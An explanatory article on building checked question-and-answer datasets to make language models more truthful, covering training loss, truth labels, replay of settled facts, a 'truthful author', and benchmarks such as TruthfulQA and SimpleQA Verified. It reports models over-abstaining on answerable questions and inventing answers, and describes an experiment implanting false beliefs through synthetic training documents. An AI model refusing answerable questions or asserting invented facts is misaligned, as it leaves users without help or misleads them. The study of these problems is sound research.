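# Curated question-and-answer datasets for teaching language models to tell fact from invention

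## What the dataset is meant to do, and how language models learn from text

A curated question-and-answer dataset, or curated set, is a collection of questions whose answers people have checked against evidence. Researchers, companies and forum users have proposed building a large one and training language models on it, so that the models learn to tell what is true from what is made up. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, get most of their information from text.

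The proposal responds to the complaint that a model learns from encyclopaedias, novels, jokes and honest mistakes alike, without labels to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also notes that statements in the training text carry no "true/false" labels, and that the model sees only examples of fluent language. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 formats, including creative writing, knowledge articles, comment sections, user reviews and spam. They had to devise the scheme because the large web collections have no such structure. Their labels give a page's format but not its accuracy, and a knowledge article can be wrong where a comment is right.

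### Next-token prediction

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model computes the probability P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) for every token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes text generation as a loop in which a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

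At each position in a real text, training measures the model's error as a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and very large if it gave the token almost no chance. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over all the text.

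Suppose that many texts in the corpus contain the words "The capital of Australia is", and that 70% of them continue with Canberra, the right answer, and 30% with Sydney. A model that assigns probability q to Canberra and 1 − q to Sydney has the average loss

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, where the loss is about 0.61. A model that gives the truth a higher probability than this has a higher loss, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the proportions in the text, including the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that the optimal model matches the distribution of its training text.

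The 70% is an average over contexts, however, and the model can use the context to make its prediction. Suppose half of these texts are reference pages, which always name Canberra, and half are casual comments, which name it 40% of the time. The average is still 70%, but the model with the lowest loss now assigns Canberra a probability near 1 after the opening of a reference page and 0.4 after the opening of a casual comment. Without any labels, it has learned a difference between the two kinds of text that correlates with accuracy. The loss doesn't push the model to give the reference-page answer to a casually worded question, and much of the hope for a curated dataset is that further training could.

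### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Training a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text is called pretraining, and a model that has only been pretrained is a base model. One well-documented case is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, with most from a web crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

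Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The simplest form applies the same loss to example questions with good answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that these later stages used 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, which is less than 1% of the pretraining amount.

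A curated set of 100,000 questions, at 50 tokens per question and answer, comes to five million tokens, less than a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. If the corpus held 1,000 texts about the Australian capital in the proportions above, adding one checked answer would raise the share naming Canberra from 70% to 70.03%. Raising it to 90% would take 2,000 copies of that answer. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data out of pretraining partly because there is often too little of it to make a difference at that scale, even with machine-written additions. They added it in midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens that follows pretraining. A curated set is therefore most likely to make a difference late in training, when it is mixed with far less web text.

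### What "made up" can mean

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes fiction from lying by what the audience knows. Novelists and actors knowingly say false things, but they expect the audience to take them as fiction. Models need fiction in their training text if they are to write stories or answer questions about them, but they may then repeat a line from a story in reply to a plain question about the world. A curated dataset could help because thousands of plain questions with real-world answers would teach the model to treat such questions as being about the real world by default.

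Common misconceptions are different, because people repeat them in good faith and in the same tone as facts. *Truthful AI* (2021), an early and detailed treatment of how to train models to tell the truth, gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brains. False answers that a model gives because people often write them are called imitative falsehoods, and TruthfulQA is a well-known test for them. The cause is the same as in the Canberra example, so a larger model, which is better at predicting text, is not necessarily more truthful. *Truthful AI* calls that argument speculative, and Kalai and colleagues cite several fine-tuning methods that have since reduced misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. A curated dataset suits this kind of falsehood best, because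 widespread misconceptions are limited in number and reference works already correct most of them.

A model trained to predict text learns deliberate falsehoods, such as propaganda, fraud and hoaxes, the same way it learns misconceptions, because the training loss doesn't depend on the writer's purpose. Deliberate falsehoods are harder for curators to cover because people keep producing new ones. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims then circulating online and counted 39 major errors in five months. When it asked about an AI-generated picture of a damaged cabin window, supposedly on a Ryanair flight, most of the chatbots answered that the picture was real. Some gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. A curated dataset can likewise correct older hoaxes, but it can't include ones that appear after it is compiled.

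The last kind is the model's own invention. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. Presumably no text connects any of those days with Kalai, and the model produced them because a date normally follows such a question. Shanahan and colleagues list three reasons why a person might say something false: mistaken belief, intent to deceive, and a tendency to make things up. They argue that only the last applies directly to a chatbot, which has no beliefs or intentions in the literal sense.

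A curated set works against inventions only indirectly. It can supply the missing fact for the questions it contains, or train the model to reply "I don't know". Removing errors from the corpus does not eliminate inventions, since an invention need not copy an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that well-trained base models still produce some false statements when every training text is correct.

An invented falsehood that a model presents as fact is a hallucination, but usage varies. OpenAI applies the word to any plausible but false statement from a model, including misconceptions. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, distinguishes hallucinations, which are inconsistent with the training data or the text that the user supplied, from factual errors, which are inconsistent with the world. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a model whose training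 ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may still name France as champion. Under the *HalluLens* definitions, that is a factual error but not a hallucination, whereas a model that happens to guess a birthday correctly has hallucinated a true statement. New or corrected facts help with the World Cup error, while preventing the birthday guess calls for a model that recognises the limits of what its training data contained.

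### Stating, judging and abstaining

People who want a model to "know what is true" often treat separate skills as one, including stating facts and judging whether a given statement is true. Researchers usually test the ability to state facts with closed-book questions, which the model must answer from its weights, without search or supplied documents. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine-tune a "BS detector" model*, proposes training a model only to judge statements, with passages as input and verdicts as output. One of its examples pairs a paragraph about a volcano on the planet Zordox with the verdict that this is "likely a work of fiction".

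Kalai and colleagues argue that producing a valid answer is in a sense harder than judging whether a given answer is valid, because a model that produces one has implicitly judged all the candidates. A model can score well at judging while knowing very little. For example, if it is shown randomly chosen dates as people's birthdays and answers "false" every time, it will be right about 364 times in 365 without knowing a single birthday, but to state someone's birthday it must find the right date.

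The remaining skill is knowing when one does not know, which shows itself in abstention, a reply such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models are almost equal at stating facts. They differ enormously in how often they assert something false.

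A model can abstain too often, though. Bang and colleagues drew questions from Wikipedia and counted refusals as faults, because they assumed the models had seen the answers in training. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4%. When they answered, Llama was wrong 27% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. But GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly and Llama only 32%, and Llama could presumably have answered some of the questions it declined.

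A list of questions with correct answers directly trains a model to state facts. To train it to judge whether an answer is true, curators must also include false answers, marked as false. Teaching a model when to say "I don't know" is harder with a fixed list, because the right questions for that answer depend on the model, and checking that an answer is correct doesn't show whether a particular model can supply it. *Truthful AI* notes that in ordinary text, people write "I don't know" about things they don't know themselves, which are different from the things a model doesn't know.

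### Uses of a curated set, and what they assume

The most direct use of such a dataset is as extra training text, with the model learning to predict the checked answers as it would any other text. *Truthful AI* describes a broader version that adds newly written accurate texts and puts more emphasis on textbooks and academic papers. It also proposes annotating texts for truth, so that the model sees falsehoods marked as false. *How to decrease LLMs' hallucinations*, by Ilina, Ceberio and colleagues, proposes that whenever developers teach a model something new, they train it again on a list of settled questions, because each round of training also changes the weights behind older knowledge.

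A curated set can also serve as a test, and its answer key can be used to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. But once a model has trained on a question, a right answer may only show that it memorized the answer, so Bang and colleagues generate new questions for each evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues also found that question-and-answer data tends to have an outsized effect on test results, which makes it hard to tell what other training data contributed.

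All of these uses depend on people being able to check answers at scale, and those who have tried report that the work is slow. Ad Fontes Media's *AI Struggles to Detect False Information*, written soon after the launch of ChatGPT, describes a collection of about 45,000 news items, each rated by at least three people of differing politics, and calls it the largest of its kind. The company has an interest in the value of such ratings, but its collection is still tiny compared with the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Its raters use a five-point scale because many statements are neither plainly true nor plainly false. Ratings can also go out of date. Machines can write answer keys far faster. Bang and colleagues had a language model produce 5,000 questions and answers from Wikipedia pages, and found that 2.8% of the answers they checked were wrong.

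Training on the checked answers must also generalise, since no list will contain most of what users ask. Learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model work out another's, but a habit of answering like a reference work, or of abstaining, might carry over to new questions. *Truthful AI* predicted that habits would carry over only weakly in the systems of its day, so that a model trained mainly on scholarly questions about politics might fail in a heated Twitter debate, or on number theory.

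The proposal also assumes that a model can learn what is true from text alone. The model receives checked answers only as tokens, and *Truthful AI* suggests adding maps, pictures and sensor readings that bear on whether a statement is true. Without such data, a model might learn to give the answers its curators would accept rather than learn what is true. Training on the set rewards only the accepted answer, so it cannot distinguish between these two outcomes. They differ on questions that the curators got wrong or could not answer.

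## Three proposals: truth labels, settled facts and a truthful author

Published versions of the idea differ in where they put the checked material. Oleg Trott, in *Recursion in AI is scary. But let’s talk solutions*, proposes labeling passages of web text. Ilina and colleagues would keep a list of settled questions and reuse it in every later round of training. Abram Demski (2025), in *Dream, Truth, & Good*, would train a model to write as one especially truthful author. None of them reports an experiment, so most of the evidence comes from tests of similar methods.

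### Truth labels

Trott, the creator of a widely cited program for molecular docking, argues that a model trained directly on the internet will always be untrustworthy, because so much of the text there is fictional, fabricated or wrong. He proposes that people label some of the web "true" and some of it "false", and leave the rest "unknown". The details come from a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, much of which appears in *All of Oleg Trott's Comments + Replies*. A special token before each paragraph or sentence would give its label, and there might be a fourth label, "mixed". When someone uses the model, the program would insert the "true" token at the start and after each paragraph break, and the model would continue with the kind of text that followed this token in training.

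This version of pretraining fits P(text | label) instead of the usual P(text). If checkers label a random tenth of the 1,000 texts about the Australian capital, of which 700 say Canberra and 300 say Sydney, the model trains on 70 "true" texts, 30 "false" ones and 900 "unknown". At the lowest possible loss, it gives Canberra a probability of 1 after the "true" token and 0.7 after "unknown". Without labels, adding 70 checked answers would raise Canberra's share only from 70% to 72%. The main attraction of the scheme is that the labelled texts don't have to outnumber the errors.

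The model's behaviour is harder to predict on subjects that no checker has labelled. There it has to rely on what passages labelled "true" on other subjects have in common. Those passages agree with the facts, but they may also read like reference works. If most "true" labels went to encyclopaedias and most "false" labels to comment sections, style would predict the label almost as well as accuracy does, and the model might produce errors in encyclopaedic prose. Checkers could reduce this risk by deliberately labelling some well-written false passages and some badly written true ones.

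On the forum, Brendan Long objected that companies train on poor data because nothing else exists in sufficient volume, and doubted that anyone could produce a similar amount with perfect labels. Trott replied that people would label only some of the text, "just enough to teach the model the concept of right and wrong". Trott was also assuming a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a human does. Long accepted the correction, but current models are far less efficient than that. Someone who read eight hours a day for fifty years would get through about two billion words, roughly a two-thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Trott estimates that the web holds a trillion words, and labelling a thousandth of them in 100-word paragraphs would take ten million labels. At two minutes per label, one person working full-time would need more than 180 years.

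Another participant, Nathan Helm-Burger, suggested sorting web text into clusters and having a language model describe each one and estimate its factual reliability. That would take far fewer resources, but a particular paragraph may be much more or less reliable than its cluster's average.

Long also objected that individual tokens have no truth value. Labelling whole paragraphs or sentences answers this in principle, but a paragraph may contain nine true sentences and a false one. The accurate label for much of the web would be "mixed", which wouldn't show the model which sentences were wrong. Single sentences often make no sense alone. For example, nobody can check "She won it twice" without knowing who "she" is.

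The closest experiment is by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They pretrained a 124-million-weight model on 3.32 billion tokens. In one version, an automatic classifier rated each sentence for offensiveness, and the researchers placed a "good" or "bad" token before it. When they generated text after the "good" token, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Labels on sentences or lines worked substantially better than labels on whole documents, which supports Trott's choice of a small unit. Labels also worked much better when used throughout pretraining than when introduced in a final stage, so they may be needed in the stage where a small curated set has the least influence.

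Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the content they would like models to avoid, but they tested only offensive language, personal information and the style of Python code. Software can detect all three fairly well from the text alone, whereas nothing in the wording of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shows that it is false. Anyone who could build a classifier to label billions of such sentences correctly would already have solved much of the problem.

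There is also some evidence that models absorb false statements despite a warning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 claims, from absurd ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance, to plausible ones, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. In a further test, they put a warning at the top of each document. One version stated that the document was false, and another listed the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims but not of plausible ones.

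This differed slightly from Trott's scheme because the model saw no contrasting documents labelled "true" and the researchers asked their questions without a label. A model trained on both kinds of text about the same subject, as in the Canberra example, should be more likely to learn to distinguish them. But it might still repeat a plausible hoax after the "true" token if that hoax appeared only in "false" passages.

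Labels can't supply truths that the web lacks. In an earlier exchange with Trott, John Wentworth gave the example of blueprints for a fusion power plant. Nobody can yet build a working plant, so all the blueprints online are fictional or wrong, and checkers would have nothing to label "true". At the other extreme, Wentworth expects ordinary models to do well on the proof that there are infinitely many primes, which the web usually gets right. Labels should help most between these extremes, where the right answer is available but a wrong one is common, as with popular misconceptions.

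### A list of settled facts

Ilina and colleagues contrast neural networks, in which new training can disturb old answers, with people, who hold some facts and rules so firmly that learning something new hardly affects them. Their examples for the list, L, include the world's population of 8 billion, the calculation that 1% of this is 80 million, and instances of the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Training on L together with new pairs of questions and answers would minimise the objective

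Σᵢ (yᵢ − ỹᵢ)² / σ² + Σⱼ (Yⱼ − Ỹⱼ)² / δ².

Here yᵢ is the desired answer to a new question and ỹᵢ is the model's answer, while Yⱼ and Ỹⱼ are the same for a question on the list. The constant δ is much smaller than σ. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.1, an error of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the loss on a new question and 4 on a settled one, a hundred times as much. The proposal is to stop training while the model still makes small errors on the new pairs, to avoid overfitting, but to make the settled answers practically exact.

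The formula treats answers as numbers. The natural equivalent for a language model is to multiply the usual log loss on settled answers by 100. A settled answer that the model gives a probability of 0.99 then adds about 1 to the total loss, as much as a new answer with a probability of 0.37.

Ilina and colleagues argue that the old material need not pull the weights back to where they were and prevent the model from learning, because successful networks have far more weights than training examples. Many different combinations of weights will fit the new pairs, and some of these will fit the list too.

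A network with two weights illustrates the argument. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. A settled question has the input (1, 0) and the answer 0, which the network already gives. A new question has the input (1, 1) and the answer 1. Gradient descent on the new question alone raises both weights to 0.5, so the network answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the settled question changes from 0 to 0.5. Training on both questions leads to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which fits both exactly.

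If the network has only w₁, no value fits both questions. The weighted objective becomes (1 − w₁)² + 100w₁², which is smallest at w₁ = 1/101, so the network keeps the settled answer and learns almost nothing new.

Language models can have far fewer weights than training tokens. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite 7 to 20 training tokens per weight for models that make the best use of their training compute, and up to 60,000 for small models built to run on little compute. The weights still outnumber the handful of new pairs, as Ilina and colleagues assume, but they also store everything else from pretraining, which appears in neither sum of the objective. In one experiment, Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to English-trained models with six million weights. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse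 at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

Researchers call the general technique replay: developers mix old material into new training so that the model doesn't forget it. Marek and colleagues minimise the loss on the new text plus λ times a loss on the old, which has the same form as the settled-facts objective. With λ = 10, replay almost stopped a model of 205 million weights from forgetting its general training while it learned from mathematical text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that very little old text is enough. After 1,500 fine-tuning runs, they modelled the part of forgetting that depends on replay as

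A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α,

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N the number of weights and p the share of pretraining text in the mix. The other letters are constants that depend on the subject. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so replaying 1% of pretraining text divides this term by about 4. The authors recommend 1% as a rule of thumb.

These results make the basic mechanism credible, but they don't show that a list of facts would work as well as a sample of general text. *Replay on Demand* (2026) adjusts the amount of replay according to how much the loss on old text has risen, so it can react only to forgetting that shows up in that text. A list about capitals and arithmetic might protect those answers while the model gets worse at chemistry. Even replaying the right kind of material can fail to prevent forgetting. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet,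 Bornschein and colleagues trained models on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. The models quickly lost the earlier facts, and replaying them only partly helped.

The wording of the list matters too. When Marek and colleagues taught a small Llama model a programming language, replaying another model's pretraining text with ordinary training caused more forgetting than using no replay. They suspect this happened because the model was also learning an unfamiliar kind of text. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on the same text avoided the problem, but that method also preserves old errors, which would defeat the purpose of a checked list. Slocum and colleagues found that a model trained on paraphrases of a single text could answer direct questions about a claim, while training on varied documents made it much better at using the claim in related reasoning.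 Their experiments implanted false claims, but a list with one wording per fact may have the same weakness.

Ilina and colleagues name longer training as the main drawback. Replay can also slow the learning of new material, an effect that *Forget Forgetting* (2025) describes in image classifiers with a very large store of old examples. A high weight on settled facts makes outdated ones harder to correct. For example, once the world's population is no longer 8 billion, the objective will penalise the newer figure a hundred times as heavily as an error on a new question until someone updates the list.

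A more basic limitation is that the list protects only against drift, the loss of correct answers the model used to give. The paper's first example of a hallucination is an invented citation, which a model can produce without having lost any of those answers. To prevent this, the list would have to include the journals' contents pages, or the model would need training to detect when it has not learned of a suitable paper.

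### A truthful author

Demski divides a language model's work into three layers, which current training mixes together. The "dream machine" predicts text of every kind, the "truth machine" answers accurately, and the "good machine" gives helpful, honest and harmless replies. Demski wants to train for truth while preserving the model's ability to write fiction or imitate a historical figure.

In the dream layer, the model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each author, and others for details such as the date. Developers supply the author's name if they know it; otherwise, the model infers a vector. Training adjusts the vectors to help predict the text, and keeps an author's vector the same across everything that person wrote. A user could later set the author vector directly to imitate one author or a blend of several.

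A commenter pointed out that the same person writes differently in journal papers, blog posts and tweets. Demski would use the date and other metadata to account for most of that variation. The variation matters a good deal for truthfulness, since a scientist may be careful in a paper but careless on Twitter.

The truth layer is an additional author. If knowledgeable writers differ from others along some direction in the space of vectors, developers could move the vector as far as possible in that direction. Demski thinks it more realistic to fine-tune the whole network so that a maximally knowledgeable author can exist. Part of the training would have this author imitate all the others so that it could use their knowledge. The good layer is another author, which draws on the truth layer and talks to most users.

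Choosing such an author would work like the reference-page opening in the Canberra example. Some experiments with source tags suggest that cues like these can help. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put web addresses before training texts and later improved answers to common-knowledge questions by using an invented address, factquizmaster.com. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that such training can make a model worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, and users' questions are often short.

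Slocum and colleagues also offer some support for separating authors. Their warnings failed to stop the model from adopting plausible falsehoods, but putting an instruction in training conversations to pretend that the claim was true did prevent it. They suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role. The same instruction worked less well on ordinary documents, which make up most web text.

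The most serious objection came from a commenter on Demski's post, who argued that a model invents more when it imitates someone with maximum knowledge. Suppose a user asks a model to write as an all-knowing oracle, then asks how many fingers they are holding up behind their back. An oracle would know, so the most likely continuation is a number such as "three", although the model has no information about this. The commenter wanted the imitated author to have exactly the same knowledge as the model, and cited experiments on fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts.

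DeepSeek-V3's invented birthdays for Adam Kalai fit the same pattern. Demski's own account suggests a fix, because it describes the truthful author as a real author, the AI itself. An author with access to everything in the network and nothing more would have to say "I don't know" about the fingers and the birthday. Training a model to answer like this author is different from aiming for the greatest possible knowledge, and a fixed list of correct answers would not teach the model to do it.

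### What each dataset would need

| Proposal | Size | Labels | Unit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | Some of the web, no figure | True, false, unknown, perhaps mixed | Paragraph or sentence | Unspecified labellers |
| Ilina and colleagues | A list, no figure | None, since every answer is settled | Question and answer | Unspecified; only facts beyond doubt |
| Demski | Metadata for part of the corpus, plus questions for the truthful author | Author, date and other metadata; correct answers | Document, then question and answer | Possibly each user |

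An ordinary curated set comes closest to the list of settled facts. To use it for truth labels, curators would have to add false statements and turn many answers into longer passages, since the model is supposed to write whole paragraphs after the "true" token. For the truthful author, they would have to add questions the model cannot answer and revise them for each new model.

Disagreements about the truth would affect the proposals differently. With a single "true" token, labellers must give each passage one verdict. They could mark disputed passages "unknown", but a scientific controversy would then get the same label as a page that nobody had read. Ilina and colleagues avoid disputes by admitting only facts beyond doubt, which leaves out many questions on which users need help. Demski would allow several truthful authors, adapted to users with different standards of truth. A user could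 then choose a standard by which a popular misconception counts as true, and the model would present it as fact.

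## Checking the answers: TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

All three proposals need people to check answers, and the best accounts of that work come from question sets built as tests. A published test needs an answer key that others will accept, so its authors usually describe their rules and sometimes estimate their errors. The three sets below are small, the largest having 4,326 questions, but they show which parts of the work take effort.

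### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction, and have a median length of nine words. Each comes with several true answers, several false ones and a source. The researchers tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them, using what they had learned about the model's weaknesses.

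TruthfulQA counts a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false, although it is true according to astrology. The fiction questions come close to the original aim of the proposal. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories.

Two outside researchers checked TruthfulQA's answer key. One saw 100 questions, each with a true and a false answer, and disagreed with the authors about which was true on 7% of them. The other answered 250 questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, and the authors marked 6% of these answers false. The authors suspect that the outside researchers made mistakes in some of these cases, perhaps from lack of time. Even so, about one answer in fifteen was open to challenge, although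 three specialists had written the set by hand.

TruthfulQA also describes a smaller version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to judge answers to its questions true or false. The training data were 6,900 answers its authors had written and about 15,500 model answers that people had labelled. The fine-tuned model agreed with human judges on 90–96% of answers from models left out of its training. Those answers were to the same questions it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that it could judge answers on other subjects.

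Critics have since found several weaknesses. About 60% of the listed sources are English Wikipedia pages, which are reasonable sources for a question about earthworms but weaker ones for a question about politics. Some questions have no settled answer, such as what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. The accepted answer, the loss of innocence in children, is an interpretation.

The same question shows how a guesser can do well on the multiple-choice version. Three of its four options say in different words that the song is about drugs. Only one option can be right, so a guesser can rule out those three and pick the fourth. A program that relied on such clues, without seeing the questions, chose correctly about two-thirds of the time. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* explains that the paraphrases originally helped graders recognise the many ways a model might word an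 answer in free text. They became a problem when other people showed models all the options at once.

In January 2025 the team released a version with one true and one false option per question, matched where possible in format and length. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the team took as evidence that models had not been exploiting the extra options. This is rather weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% with two options but at most 20% with five or more. The close correlation between models' scores on the two versions is better evidence that earlier rankings were sound.

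The wording of the answers is a more serious problem for training. *Judging by the cover*, an analysis of superficial cues in the set, reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Given equal numbers of true and false answers, one that opens with a negation is true about 81% of the time. Training on them could therefore teach a model to deny whatever a question suggests. A curated set about misconceptions needs many questions for which the surprising answer is true.

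### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA avoids disputed subjects. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had paid workers write short questions with a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The answer could not change over time, and workers had to link to a web page that supported it. They also checked four replies from OpenAI models and kept the question only if at least one was wrong.

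A second worker then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers matched and the second worker agreed that the answer was indisputable and would not change over time. The two workers' sources also had to come from at least two different websites. Language models flagged questions that broke the rules, corrected the grammar and compared the two answers.

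To estimate the remaining errors, Wei and colleagues gave 1,000 of the finished questions to a third worker. The automatic grader marked 56 of this worker's answers as wrong:

- In 15 cases the grader itself had made a mistake.
- In 7 the worker had given an incomplete answer, such as a year without the month.
- In 6 the worker had contradicted the source they cited, for example by misreading it.
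- The remaining 28 revealed a real fault in the question or its answer.

They therefore put the error rate at about 3%, or some 130 questions in the whole set.

This estimate includes only faults that caused the third worker to give a different answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and if all three workers relied on the same mistaken article, they would all agree. Requiring a second website helps less than it seems to, since many sites copy from Wikipedia.

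### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cut SimpleQA down to a cleaner set, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). They did the work themselves, with help from language models, and published the question count after every stage.

| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | – | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 224 | 2,871 |
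| Remove questions with very similar wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Remove sources whose publishers restrict AI crawlers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 101 | 1,117 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 44 | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 73 | 1,000 |

SimpleQA Verified removed about three-quarters of SimpleQA's questions, mostly for reasons other than errors. Of the 3,326 removals, half were for repetition, 24% were to respect publishers' wishes and 19% were to improve balance. Only 145, about 4%, were removed because their sources conflicted or were ambiguous.

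Many of the repeated questions had good answers. For example, 119 asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues attribute this repetition to workers' incentives. Someone paid to write difficult questions can find one obscure list and work through it. This distorts a test, because a model that has memorized the list gains 119 points. In a training set, each founding date is still a separate fact, but the money would be better spent on subjects that people ask about.

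The 145 removals were 12% of the 1,218 questions that reached that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated. Part of the difference probably comes from the order of the stages. When Haas and colleagues chose between similar questions earlier, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and a question with a wrong answer in the key will usually look like one of these. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, all three models appear to fail every one of them, and they also all fail 40% of the other 970. Among the questions that all three fail, 30 out of 418, or 7%, would then have a wrong key. So 12% is too high as an estimate for the original set, although it leaves out questions whose answers the researchers corrected.

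Haas and colleagues removed a numerical question if its sources disagreed with the answer key by more than 5%. They then gave many of the remaining numerical answers an acceptable range, though small counts still have to be exact. For example, the original key lists 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

These repairs noticeably changed scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, had an F1 score of 54.0% before the source checks. (F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those attempted.) The score rose to 56.5% once the conflicting questions were gone and to 58.4% with the new ranges, although the model had not changed. It fell to 55.6% after the last stage, which removed easy questions.

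### Scores in 2026

Models have improved quickly on this set. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026 DeepSeek listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.6%, its own V4 Pro at 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 46.2% and GPT-5.4 at 45.3%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described the same month, reached 70.2%, according to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

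Some of these gaps reflect willingness to guess more than knowledge. When Epoch AI ran *SimpleQA Verified* without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong, and refusals have fallen from an average of 15% to under 1%. The test now measures recall better but, by design, no longer measures the skill of abstaining. Epoch AI also suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen the questions in training.

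Results are similar on a newer and larger set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A language model wrote its 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. In September 2026 the highest accuracy was 67%, by Claude Fable 5.1. Higher accuracy can come with more errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that the version called Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

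Haas and colleagues found, by contrast, that models with web search scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. The answers are on the public web, and models can recognise them there. Without search, the best models miss the remaining quarter of the questions because they can't recall the answers. Training on checked answers could teach them the ones in the set, but search already provides those and many others.

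### Why some answers resist checking

Ambiguity is the easiest problem to fix. Wei and colleagues give the example of where Barack and Michelle Obama met, to which both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct answers. Their workers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. Some ambiguous questions still got through, including one about the distance between two cities that didn't specify driving or flying, and one about an exhibition that had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in both 2014 and 2015. But users often ask vague questions, and a model trained only on precise ones gets no practice in noticing that a question has two answers.

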